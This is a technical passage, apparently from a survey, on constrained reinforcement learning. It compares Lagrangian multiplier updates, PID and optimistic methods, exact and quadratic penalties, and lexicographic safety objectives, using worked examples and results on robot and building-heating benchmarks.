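The first row shows the full method. Limiting the excess made overruns much rarer and smaller, while adding the stock without changing the constraint did not. The full method still does not meet its constraint as written. Calculated from the figures, its average excess is about 0.6 per episode, compared with about 7.6 for an average limit with the same random budgets. Some excess is expected because the multiplier rises only when the measured excess is above a small tolerance, without which the multiplier could never fall.

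The full method also earned more reward than every existing method in the comparison on all 16 navigation tasks in the benchmark, which checks only whether the mean cost is below 25. On the car task, the best earlier results that met this limit were returns of about 29 with a learned model of the environment and 22 without one. The variant with an average limit and no stock also met the benchmark's limit and earned 36.7, more than the full method. Much of the improvement on this task therefore seems to come from parts that all five variants share, such as the critic, rather than from the new constraint. The new constraint adds control over bad episodes but lowers reward somewhat.

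Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theoretical analysis as a key limitation of their method. Earlier work by Ávila Pires and colleagues implies that dynamic programming can solve the problem for a fixed λ, but that result assumes a discounted stock. The tested method uses an undiscounted stock because it performed better. Moghimi and Ávila Pires leave open what can be guaranteed when λ is trained too.

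#### Earlier penalties on augmented states

Two earlier methods also add past cost to the state, but they put the penalty into the reward at each step. Sauté RL replaces the reward with a large negative constant once the agent is over budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that this penalizes slight and severe overruns equally, so the agent gets little guidance on how to improve.

In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues make the penalty depend on the accumulated cost. When this total first exceeds the budget, the penalty is λ times the whole cost so far, and afterwards it is λ times each new cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that this creates a sudden jump at the budget, which the critic has to learn. They add that the method's single critic becomes outdated whenever λ changes.

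The objection about the jump does not apply to Jiang and colleagues' second version, which penalizes only cost above the budget. Its penalties add up to λ(C − b)₊, the same quantity Moghimi and Ávila Pires use. The resulting constraint limits the expected excess over a fixed budget, although Jiang and colleagues call it a CVaR constraint, which would limit the average cost of the worst episodes.

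They also argue that a smaller λ is enough if only overruns are penalized. In their example, two routes each earn 8 at cost 5, and a third earns 3 at cost 3. The expected cost may be at most 4, and the agent must take each route at least 10% of the time. The ordinary weighted sum switches to the third route at λ = 2.5, and their penalty does so at λ = 1. But both methods then take the third route 80% of the time and earn 4, whereas taking it half the time would earn 5.5 at an expected cost of exactly 4. With an average limit, the expected cost therefore drops by the same step under their penalty as under the ordinary weighted sum.

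### Limits in each state or for each prompt

A low average over all states can hide a high cost in one of them. The designer can instead set a limit d(s) on the expected immediate cost in each state. In terms of visit frequencies, the requirement is:

Σₐ x(s, a)(c(s, a) − d(s)) ≤ 0 for every s

This is linear in x, so the duality argument still works for finite problems, but with one weight per state. The combined reward is:

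r(s, a) − λ(s)(c(s, a) − d(s))

The threshold d(s) no longer drops out, because the agent's actions affect how often it visits each state.

If each state is a prompt to a language model, the policy does not affect which prompts arrive, so the threshold drops out again. The designer still needs a separate weight for each prompt. In the earlier example with gains of 8 and 4, limiting the fast action to 30% on both kinds of prompt requires weights of 8.85 and 4.85. Users keep writing new prompts, so in practice something would have to predict the weight from the prompt.

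If the cost of every action must stay below a limit and the designer knows the costs, the simplest solution is to remove the actions that exceed it, which makes a weight unnecessary. Wachi and colleagues consider step-by-step limits easier to handle than cumulative ones, both in theory and in practice. They also show how to rewrite a limit on expected total cost as a series of limits on expected cost at each step. But those limits depend on how much of the total limit the policy has already used on average, so the designer cannot specify them in advance.

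### Costs with their own discount factor

If the cost has a discount factor γ_c that differs from the reward's γ, the weighted objective becomes:

J_R − λJ_C = E[ Σ γᵗ( rₜ − λ(γ_c/γ)ᵗcₜ ) ]

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 for reward and γ_c = 0.99 for cost, the weight on cost relative to reward grows by 10% per step, so after 50 steps it is 117 times as large as at the start. A single reward function can still express this growing weight if the state includes the time step.

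*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows what can go wrong without a record of time, using the example of someone who chooses between work and play each day. When the example is written as a reward and a cost, a day of play earns 0.5 and costs 0.3 in lost work. The discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for lost work, and λ is 1.

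Playing today is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02, and each later day of play also has a negative value. The best plan is therefore to play today and work every day after that. But an agent that makes a fresh plan each day will play every day, for a total of 1 − 3 = −2, while working every day would have given 0. A memoryless policy cannot play exactly once, and the best one never plays.

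Pitis proves that no reward defined on the original states and actions can reasonably combine objectives with arbitrary discount factors. A reasonable combination must, among other conditions, keep plans consistent over time and rate two options equally whenever every objective does. Such a reward exists when the discount factors are equal. To handle unequal ones, he expands the state, which requires one more parameter per objective.

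### Absolute priority for safety

Some designers may want safety to come first, with reward deciding only between equally safe policies. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines this with an axiom called Safety First. The axiom applies to an unsafe outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative.

Safety First violates an assumption behind single rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a single reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One of them, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Under Safety First, no such gamble exists when A and B are safe and C is unsafe, because any gamble with a positive chance of C is worse than B, and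 a gamble with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B.

No finite weight λ on the safety cost gives safety absolute priority over reward in all environments. Suppose the cost is the probability of the unsafe outcome, and an action adds Δ to the reward and ε to that probability. The weighted sum favours the action whenever Δ > λε. With Δ = 6 and λ = 1,000,000, the agent accepts any added risk below six in a million. A larger λ lowers this threshold, but for any finite λ it stays above zero.

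In one known finite environment, a finite weight on risk can be enough to make the agent minimize risk first. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference between their risks. Any weight above the largest difference in reward divided by this smallest difference in risk works. For example, if rewards differ by at most 6 and unequal risks differ by at least 0.001, any weight above 6,000 works. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

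Two numbers, compared in lexicographic order, can represent Safety First in general. The first is the probability of a safe outcome minus 1. The second, which matters only if the first is tied, is in effect the expected reward with unsafe episodes counted as 0. With finitely many states and actions and suitable discounting, some deterministic policy is provably optimal from every starting state, which is not guaranteed in a CMDP.

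Lexicographic order selects the policies with the lowest risk and, among those, the ones with the highest reward. If a policy with no risk exists, the result is the same as constraining risk to zero. Otherwise, the constrained problem has no solution, but lexicographic order still selects the policies with the lowest risk.

### The case for finite trade-offs

Few designers would accept the consequences of giving safety absolute priority over reward. Every car trip carries some risk of a fatal crash, so a car that puts safety strictly first would stay parked if that were even slightly safer. Anyone who lets the car drive has accepted some risk in exchange for its usefulness. Estimation errors also make it rare for two policies to have exactly the same estimated risk, so reward would hardly ever affect the choice between them, and noise in the estimates could decide it.

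Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice. Some lexicographic methods soften the priority by allowing a little slack in the first objective. If the slack is a fixed amount of risk above the minimum, the problem is again an ordinary constrained one, with a finite weight on risk wherever the duality result holds.

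*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that designers should ask whether the five axioms fit their goal before they express it as a single reward. A single reward often does fit the goal of a designer who accepts trade-offs but worries about severe accidents, provided that the cost reflects severity. If the harm in the opening example happens in one step, the designer can square it. The steady policy then has an expected cost of 0.09 and the risky policy 9, so at equal reward the ordinary weighted sum gives the steady policy a higher score at every positive weight. The state needs to include past cost only if harm builds up over several steps and its severity depends on the total.

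## Learning the weight during training

Even with a suitable cost and threshold, a designer has to find λ. A primal-dual method adjusts λ while the policy trains. In the two-action example, the method brings λ close to 6, but the policy may keep switching between always fast and always safe. Several newer methods are designed to make training settle on a single good policy.

### The primal-dual loop

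Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate J_C as the average total cost of those episodes.
3. Update the critics, then change the policy in the direction that raises the combined advantage A_R − λA_C.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO for the third step of this loop. *SGPC* (2026) lists SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag as other members of the family. Both build on algorithms that reuse old experience, and they update the policy to increase Q_R − λQ_C instead of an advantage.

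The fourth step is gradient descent on the dual function D(λ), the maximized Lagrangian. Suppose π maximizes the Lagrangian at λ. At any other weight λ′, the maximum is at least what π achieves there:

D(λ′) ≥ J_R(π) − λ′(J_C(π) − d) = D(λ) − (λ′ − λ)(J_C(π) − d)

The right-hand side is a straight line in λ′ that touches D at λ and never rises above it. Its slope is −(J_C(π) − d), so moving downhill means adding η(J_C − d) to λ. The floor at 0 keeps λ from becoming negative. A batch of episodes is enough to estimate the slope of D without computing D. This assumes π is optimal for the current λ, but real training takes only a few steps toward an optimal policy in each round.

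### Fully optimized policies in the two-action example

If the third step finds the best policy exactly and η = 0.1, λ changes in one of two ways each round. When λ is below 6, the best policy is always fast and λ rises by 0.07, and when λ is above 6, the best policy is always safe and λ falls by 0.03.

The policies follow the same pattern as the choices of the agent that kept adjusting its multiplier after training. Once λ has climbed from 0, it stays between 5.97 and 6.06, and three of every ten policies are fast (if the solver chooses the safe action at exactly 6). That agent switched between actions as it operated, but here the designer has to deploy one policy, with a cost of either 1 or 0. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 6 but doesn't produce a policy with a cost between 0 and 1.

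### What the average guarantees

Researchers call the policy and multiplier at each round an iterate. The classic guarantees apply to the average of the iterates and can be proved from the update rule in a few lines.

Write g for a policy's excess cost, J_C − d. Each round raises λ by at least ηg, so after K rounds:

average g ≤ (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK)

If λ stays bounded, which the Slater condition ensures, the average excess shrinks toward zero or below. In the example, λ is about 6 after 1,000 rounds, so the average cost exceeds the limit by 6/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.06. After 10,000 rounds, the excess is 0.006.

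For the reward, each policy maximizes the Lagrangian at its own λ, so its reward is at least R*(d) + λg. Squaring the update rule gives:

(new λ)² ≤ λ² + 2ηλg + η²g²

Solving this for λg and averaging over the rounds, with λ₀ = 0 and g never larger than B in size, gives:

average J_R ≥ R*(d) − ηB²/2

This bound on lost reward is the same as for the agent that kept adjusting its multiplier. Reducing η tightens it but loosens the bound on cost. If η is proportional to 1/√K, both errors shrink like 1/√K, so reaching an error of ε requires on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

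These bounds apply to a policy drawn at random from the stored policies. Under a last-iterate guarantee, the policy at the end of training is itself close to a constrained optimum.

### Why small policy steps also circle

Changing the policy gradually allows values of p between 0 and 1, but that alone does not make training converge. The Lagrangian of the two-action example can be written as:

5.8 + (6 − λ)(p − 0.3)

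Suppose each round adds η(6 − λ) to p and η(p − 0.3) to λ, using the old values of both. When p is above 0.3, λ rises. Once λ passes 6, p starts to fall, but λ continues to rise until p drops below 0.3. At that point λ is still above 6, so p keeps falling.

The pair therefore circles the solution, p = 0.3 and λ = 6. Each step is at right angles to the line toward the solution, so it leaves the pair slightly farther away. If the pair starts at p = 0.4 and λ = 6, with η = 0.1, its distance from the solution grows from 0.10 to 0.16 in 100 rounds. *ReLOAD* shows the same outward spiral on the function xy, which is this problem with the solution moved to zero.

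### Two time scales

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes the multiplier change much more slowly than the policy. If a_k is the policy's step size in round k and b_k the multiplier's, the theory requires:

Σ a_k = ∞, Σ b_k = ∞, Σ (a_k² + b_k²) < ∞, and b_k/a_k → 0

For example, a_k = 1/k^0.6 and b_k = 1/k meet these conditions. The infinite sums allow the policy and λ to move any distance during training, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out. The last condition makes λ change so slowly relative to the policy that it is almost constant during policy updates.

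If the noise and the iterates also stay bounded, the theorem guarantees that training converges with probability 1 to a fixed point. That point satisfies the limit if reward values are bounded and every local minimum of the expected cost is within the limit. The theorem gives no convergence rate and does not guarantee that the final policy earns the most reward possible.

Two-time-scale proofs generally also assume that the policy training converges to at a fixed λ changes continuously with λ. In the two-action example, that policy jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 at λ = 6, so updating the multiplier more slowly only brings training closer to the fully optimized case, where the policies alternate. Adding an entropy bonus makes the change continuous.

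#### Does a large enough weight solve the problem?

Tessler and colleagues motivate the slow multiplier by remarking that the solution of the weighted problem converges to the constrained solution as λ increases. The two-action example contradicts this. Every weight above 6, however large, gives the safe policy, which earns 4, while the constrained solution earns 5.8. In general, a very large weight selects a policy with the lowest attainable cost. That policy solves the constrained problem only if no policy within the limit earns more.

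The robot experiments in "Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" (RCPO), which limit average torque to 25%, show the same effect. With λ fixed at 100, the swimming robot averaged 2.4% torque and earned a reward of 11.7, while with RCPO it averaged 24% and earned 72.7. The humanoid robot averaged 30.5% torque even with λ = 100, which is above the limit, so in practice a large weight may not ensure safety either.

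The remark isn't a problem for RCPO's update, which lowers λ whenever the cost is below the limit. But finding a policy near the limit doesn't guarantee a good reward. Without any penalty, the two-legged Walker2d robot used 24.6% torque and earned a reward of 3,364, so the right weight was apparently close to 0. With RCPO, it used 25.2% torque and earned 592.

### Reacting to the current excess

Stooke and colleagues treated the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat that adjusts heating to hold a temperature. The usual update is integral control, because λ depends on the accumulated excess cost. They added two terms to obtain proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

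λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

Here I is the accumulated excess, which cannot fall below 0, and K_P, K_I and K_D are constants that the designer chooses. Setting K_P and K_D to 0 gives the usual update with η = K_I. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess. The derivative term raises the weight while the cost is rising, even before the cost reaches the limit.

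The damped multiplier that solved the cosine-sine problem also added a proportional term. In the circling example, adding 1 × (p − 0.3) to the weight used to train the policy cuts the distance from 0.1 to about 0.001 in 100 rounds.

This depends on the policy changing gradually. If the policy is a deterministic optimum in every round, a PID controller can change the timing of the policy's switches but can't produce p = 0.3.

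### Regularized updates

Ding and colleagues proved last-iterate guarantees for two methods that update the policy and multiplier together, with the same constant step size. The first, regularized policy gradient primal-dual (RPG-PD), uses the entropy bonus and the penalty on the multiplier that an earlier section described. It multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ(s, a)) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where Q includes the bonus. A small minimum probability for every action keeps Q bounded. The multiplier's update becomes:

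λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d)

The method also keeps λ between 0 and an upper bound based on the Slater condition. The factor 1 − ητ shrinks λ slightly in every round, which damps the circling.

The theorem covers finite problems with exact values and assumes the Slater condition. The distance to the regularized solution shrinks by a factor of about e^(−ητ) per round, down to a level that depends on η/τ. Since regularization also moves the solution, τ has to be small, and η much smaller than τ. With τ proportional to ε² and η to ε⁴, on the order of (1/ε⁶) log²(1/ε) rounds are enough to bring the policy within ε of the optimal reward and at most ε over the limit.

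For ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million, whereas the 1/ε² for an average is 100. Constants also matter, so these numbers don't predict training time, but the guaranteed convergence is clearly much slower for a single policy. Ding and colleagues prove the same rate for policies that are linear in a set of features before normalization, provided the approximation and estimation errors are of order ε⁸.

A designer who can't accept the remaining excess can train with a slightly lower limit. Ding and colleagues show that for small enough ε, some reduction in the limit makes the last policy meet the original limit while keeping its reward within ε of the optimum.

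### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This extrapolates the other variable's movement and turns the path inward. If both p and λ use optimistic updates in the circling example, the distance falls from 0.10 to 0.06 in 100 rounds instead of growing to 0.16.

*ReLOAD* proves that changing only the multiplier's update, while leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm alone, isn't enough in general. Optimism in the multiplier alone amounts to a proportional term with coefficient η. In the example, that term almost exactly cancels the outward drift, leaving a steady circle. The proportional term above worked because its coefficient was ten times larger.

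#### Two algorithms and their guarantees

Ding and colleagues' second method, optimistic policy gradient primal-dual (OPG-PD), takes a trial step for both the policy and the multiplier, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the gradients from the trial. If the step size is small enough, the distance to the set of solutions shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Ding and colleagues state that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log²(1/ε) rounds, far fewer than RPG-PD needs. But the factor depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues note that the constants in the rate can be unbounded.

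Besides the Slater condition, the proof assumes that all optimal policies visit the states with the same frequencies and that an episode can start in any state. A robot that always starts at its charging dock violates the last assumption. Starting it in random places during training would fix that, but it would also change J_C, and possibly the optimal policy.

*ReLOAD* applies optimism in a form that suits neural networks. Writing Q for the action value of r − λc, its updates are:

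new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(η(2Q − previous Q))

λ ← max(0, λ + η(2J_C − previous J_C − d))

Its convergence proof covers updates to visit frequencies, where the Lagrangian is linear in each variable, and requires a step size below 1/2. The proof gives no convergence rate for constrained problems in general, and no guarantee for the version that updates policies directly. With neural networks, the code keeps a copy of the previous critic to compute both critics' action values on the same sampled states and actions.

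Many policies tie for the maximum of r − λ*c, including some that exceed the cost limit or earn less reward than it allows. The algorithm rules these out because it moves the policy and multiplier toward a saddle point together, rather than optimizing the policy from scratch with the weight fixed at λ*.

#### Experiments

In the game Catch, an agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, and the constraint limited how long it could stay on the left side. The standard method alternated between a policy that caught balls but stayed too long on the left and one that ignored balls that fell there. With *ReLOAD*, the agent waited on the right until the last moment, then caught the ball while staying within the limit. Also with *ReLOAD*, the simulated walker that had alternated between walking normally and lying down learned to move forward on its knees.

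Across five robot control tasks, ReLOAD scored higher on a combined measure of reward and excess cost than PID control or training with a fixed multiplier. The fixed value was the average of the multipliers learned in standard runs, so it only approximated λ*. The tasks were also selected because standard agents oscillate on them. According to the paper, an older benchmark had the opposite bias because its designers picked extreme thresholds to avoid oscillation.

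Ding and colleagues tested four methods. OPG-PD earned the highest reward and barely oscillated. RPG-PD earned slightly less, and a primal-dual method without either remedy ended with a policy that broke the constraint. PID control didn't oscillate but earned far less reward. All four methods used the same step size, which may not have suited PID control.

### Quadratic penalties and steeper costs

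Lu and colleagues adapted the augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool in constrained optimization, to obtain a last-iterate guarantee in 2026. With one cost limit, the objective for a fixed λ is:

J_R − [max(0, λ + β(J_C − d))² − λ²]/(2β)

Its gradient is ∇J_R − w∇J_C, with an effective weight of:

w = max(0, λ + β(J_C − d))

The method first solves this problem approximately with λ fixed, then moves λ halfway to w. In the two-action example, the best policy is the one that makes w equal to 6. With β = 10:

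| Round | λ | Best p | Effective weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 6 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 0.375 | 6 |

The distance from p = 0.3 halves each round, even though every round optimizes the policy fully. Fixing the weight at 6 would leave all policies tied. Here w rises and falls with p, so each round has only one best p. But the reward r − wc changes whenever the policy's cost does, so ordinary MDP solvers can't be applied directly. Lu and colleagues use policy gradients and recompute w as the policy changes.

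For finite problems where an episode can start in any state, they prove that the last policy is within ε on both reward and cost after a number of outer rounds on the order of 1/ε². If each round uses their policy gradient solver, the whole procedure takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. They obtain the same rate for policies that are linear in features before normalization, if the features can represent the required policies closely enough.

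In a small grid world, the augmented method and RPG-PD both converged without noticeable oscillation, while ReLOAD oscillated at first. When the policy had only 60 parameters, fewer than the number of state-action pairs, the augmented method still found the optimum, but RPG-PD and ReLOAD did poorly. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no convergence guarantee, did about as well as the augmented method. The experiment gives little reason to choose an algorithm for its convergence theorem alone once the policy class is restricted.

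Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, blame oscillation on the delay before λ responds to an excess. Their method also increases the weight at once, but adjusts the increase to how strongly the policy's parameters affect the cost. To first order, the shortest parameter step that removes an excess g = J_C − d has length g/‖∇J_C‖. This suggests an effective weight of:

λ + α · max(0, g)/‖∇J_C‖²

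The setting α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction is meant to remove in one step. At p = 0.5 in the two-action example, the excess is 0.2 and the gradient of the cost with respect to the logit is 0.25, so α = 1 adds 0.2/0.0625 = 3.2 to λ. When the cost barely changes with the parameters, the added weight can become huge, so the code clips it.

CSPO's convergence result, of order 1/ε⁶, covers only reaching a point where the gradient and the excess cost are at most ε, which need not be close to the best policy. In tests on nine robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, CSPO earned more reward on all four navigation tasks than any competing method that met the limit. On the HalfCheetah running task, however, it earned 2,008, while PID control earned 2,798 at a cost of 24.2. The researchers also used different values of α for navigation and locomotion, so part of the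 result may come from tuning.

### Learned and fixed weights on eight tasks

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared learned multipliers with the best fixed multiplier they could find, using PPO on eight simulated tasks. In four, a robot had to navigate while avoiding certain objects or areas, and in the other four it had to run as fast as possible under a speed limit. For each task, they trained with 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per value and 35 million steps per run.

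#### How return and cost vary with λ

On six of the tasks, return and cost both fell as λ rose. On the other two, return rose slightly over small ranges of λ, perhaps because of noise. The value of λ that met a given cost limit differed widely from task to task.

The return lost per unit of cost reduction also varied within tasks. On Circle, return rose steeply as the allowed cost increased to about 20, then rose little. On Button, the rate was roughly constant. On Hopper, the curve of return against cost was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The true trade-off curve is concave, so it can't become steeper as the allowed cost grows. Unless the Hopper curve's shape comes from noise or smoothing, at least some Hopper runs must have ended below the true curve.

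Spoor and colleagues multiplied the cost gradient by both λ and β, where β is the length of the reward gradient divided by that of the cost gradient. The weight on cost in these experiments was therefore λβ, rather than λ as in r − λc. In the two-action example, β would be 6, so the switch from fast to safe would occur at λ = 1. On their tasks, β could change during training, so a run with a fixed λ did not necessarily have a fixed weight on cost.

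#### How the updates compare

They then tested two cost limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for running. The table counts the results over these 16 combinations, using average cost and return over the ten seeds:

| Method | Average cost within the limit | Highest return among methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed λ | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Usual multiplier update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
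| PID control | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining case, the navigation task Goal with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. The usual update was the most reliable, with four violations of at most 11% each. PID control's worst violation was on Goal with a limit of 10, where the cost was 27.5.

Slow adjustment may explain that violation. The integral coefficient was only 0.0001, so an excess of 17 added 0.0017 to the multiplier per update. If the code updated the multiplier once per batch, the run's 1,750 updates would have raised it by about 3 at that rate. Spoor and colleagues tested only this PID setting, without a derivative term, and acknowledge that other settings could behave differently. On PointGoal with a limit of 25, their PID runs earned a reward of 24.7 at a cost of 30.8, whereas Belouadah and colleagues report a reward of 6.4 at a cost of 25.1 for PID control on a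 task with the same name.

Spoor and colleagues chose each fixed λ from smoothed curves, which could have given the wrong value. On Circle, with a cost limit of 25, their choice produced a cost of only 4.8. The poor results of fixed weights therefore don't show that a multiplier has to keep changing to work well.

The individual runs also suggest that small differences in training can put runs with the same fixed weight on either side of a step. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed weight gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428. If episode costs lie between 0 and 1,000, that is close to the largest standard deviation possible at this average, so most of the ten runs must have ended near 0 or near 1,000, even though their average was within the limit. With the usual multiplier update, the average was 315 and the standard deviation 190, so learning the weight reduced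 the spread but did not keep every run within the limit.

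## Fixed weights, penalties on excess cost, and new conditions

The weighted reward r − λc charges for every unit of cost, including cost that the limit allows. A designer can instead fix a weight w and charge only for the excess over the limit:

maximize J_R(π) − w · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

In the two-action example, this objective is 4 + 6p − w · max(0, p − 0.3). It rises by 6 per unit of p up to 0.3 and changes by 6 − w per unit above that, so for any w above 6 the maximum is at p = 0.3, the constrained optimum. A designer who knows only that λ* is below 50 can set w = 50 and get the right policy. Setting λ = 50 in the weighted reward would instead give the always-safe policy.

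### Exact penalties

A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the penalized problem the same solutions as the constrained one. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that any weight strictly above λ* is enough if the reward is concave and the cost convex. Their argument also works for a CMDP with a zero duality gap. For any policy over the limit and any w > λ*:

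J_R − w(J_C − d) < J_R − λ*(J_C − d) ≤ D(λ*) = R*(d)

Every policy over the limit therefore scores below the constrained optimum. The penalty is zero for policies within the limit, so the best of them are the constrained optima.

The weight has to be strictly above λ*. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced the P3O training method, states the theorem for weights equal to λ* as well. But in the two-action example, at w = λ* = 6, every p from 0.3 to 1 gives the same value, 5.8.

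Excess penalties can also select policies that no weight on total cost can reach. In the earlier detour example without randomizing, the detour has reward 6 and cost 0.5, which meets the threshold of 0.5. The fast action earns 10 but exceeds the threshold by 0.5. With weight w on excess cost, the fast action scores 10 − 0.5w, which is below the detour's 6 when w is above 8. In the cosine-sine problem with d = 0.3, any w above about 1.36 makes the constrained optimum the best setting.

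That is more than four times the problem's multiplier of 0.31. The proof for P3O assumes that the constrained optimum also optimizes the Lagrangian. This is false in the cosine-sine problem, so a weight just above the multiplier isn't enough there. Gradient ascent from a high starting point can still climb to the wrong end. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism of fixed weights and call them principled methods for constrained problems.

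### Why an average excess is not a reward

The excess penalty on J_C can't be rewritten as a per-step reward. In the two-action example with w above 6, only the stochastic policy p = 0.3 maximizes the penalized objective, but an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. The penalty for going fast depends on how often the policy goes fast overall, not just on the current state and action.

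Training therefore has to estimate J_C from a batch of episodes to choose its gradient, which is ∇J_R below the limit and ∇J_R − w∇J_C above it, so the weight on cost jumps between 0 and w. Suppose each update changes p by 0.001 times the slope of the objective. Then p ends up moving between about 0.299 and 0.306 with w = 7, and between about 0.21 and 0.31 with w = 100. Belouadah and colleagues add that large coefficients can amplify errors in the estimated gradients.

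Milosevic and his co-authors make the jump less abrupt by starting the penalty before the policy reaches the limit. In their experiments, an update could use 5% of the remaining allowance before the penalty applied. With the coefficient set to 30 for all eight simulated robot tasks, their method met a cost limit of 25 on six of them, while PPO-Lagrangian met it on four and PID control on five. But the early penalty can leave much of the allowance unused. On the Humanoid task, their method achieved a reward of 5,389 at a cost of 1.2, while PID control achieved 5,877 at a cost of 20.3.

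*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) also reports that the same weight, 5, worked well across its tasks, although it was intractable to estimate how large the theory requires the weight to be. In that work, a second stage refined the network's initial action.

#### Limits on single steps

If the limit applies to each step, the excess penalty becomes an ordinary reward. The violation vₜ is the amount by which the cost at step t exceeds its limit, and the total penalty is a sum over steps. The designer can therefore train on r − wv with any standard method.

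But this enforces a different requirement. If each choice in the two-action example is limited to a safety cost of 0.3, the fast action always exceeds the limit by 0.7. Any weight above 6/0.7, or about 8.6, rules it out, and the agent gets a reward of 4 instead of 5.8.

### Quadratic penalties

Squaring the excess removes the jump in the gradient:

maximize J_R(π) − w · max(0, J_C(π) − d)²

With a squared penalty, however, the best policy usually exceeds the cost limit. In the two-action example, the slope of the objective above p = 0.3 is 6 − 2w(p − 0.3), which is zero at p = 0.3 + 3/w. A weight of 10 gives p = 0.6, a weight of 100 gives 0.33, and a weight of 1,000 gives 0.303. No finite weight gives 0.3, because the squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, where a little more cost still increases reward.

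The gradient is ∇J_R − 2w · max(0, J_C − d)∇J_C, so the effective weight on cost is 2w times the current excess. At the optimum in the example, this weight is 6 for every w above about 4.3. The penalty therefore produces the right weight without tuning, but the weight stays above zero only while the cost exceeds d. In control terms, the penalty is a proportional term without the integral term that a multiplier provides.

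Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use a quadratic penalty for agents that must explore as widely as possible within a limit. Their theorem guarantees an excess of at most ε with a penalty weight on the order of 1/ε. In a grid world, raising the weight from 0.005 to 100 increased the training epochs needed for convergence from about 2,200 to 10,000. Once the weight was large enough to meet the limit, raising it further hardly changed how widely the agent explored.

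They also compared the penalty with a tuned primal-dual method. Over the last 1,000 epochs of the grid-world runs, 92% of the penalty method's policies exceeded the limit by at most 0.01, compared with 51% for the primal-dual method, which kept oscillating. A fixed penalty on the excess can therefore be steadier when a small violation is tolerable.

Two other papers use squared penalties and report problems when the weight is too small or too large. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) penalizes the squared shortfall in the probability of staying safe, and warns that small weights always lead to serious violations while large ones tend to cause rapid oscillations. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) penalizes the squared violation at each step, so ordinary policy gradients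 apply, but warns that too large a weight makes the policy overcautious. It also tightens the constraints by a safety margin, which can compensate for the excess that a quadratic penalty leaves.

### Soft and hard limits in heating control

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, by Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, tests how well a weight carries over to new buildings. The task comes from a competition in which one controller must run the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of commercial buildings it has never seen. The score is 0.6 times the comfort loss plus 0.2 times the energy cost plus 0.2 times the carbon emissions, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues treat comfort as the requirement, meaning that every zone of the building should stay within its temperature band.

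#### Planning with a model

The first experiment used a planner that predicts each zone's temperature five minutes ahead and picks the cheapest action. The hard version considers only actions that the model predicts will keep every zone in its band. The soft version considers all actions and adds w to an action's cost for each degree outside the band. Both use the same model and solver.

The table gives scores per step in thousandths, with the comfort part in brackets. The training set combined six buildings with five climates, and the new set had 48 other buildings.

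| Treatment of comfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Soft, w = 100,000 | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Soft, w = 10,000 | 8.48 (0.16) | 11.49 (1.10) |
| Soft, w = 3,000 | 9.14 (1.04) | 52.97 (44.75) |
| Soft, w = 1,000 | 142.2 (137.5) | 630.9 (629.0) |

The soft limit gave the same results as the hard one when the weight was large enough, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. With a weight of 1,000, however, the planner saved energy by largely failing to maintain comfort.

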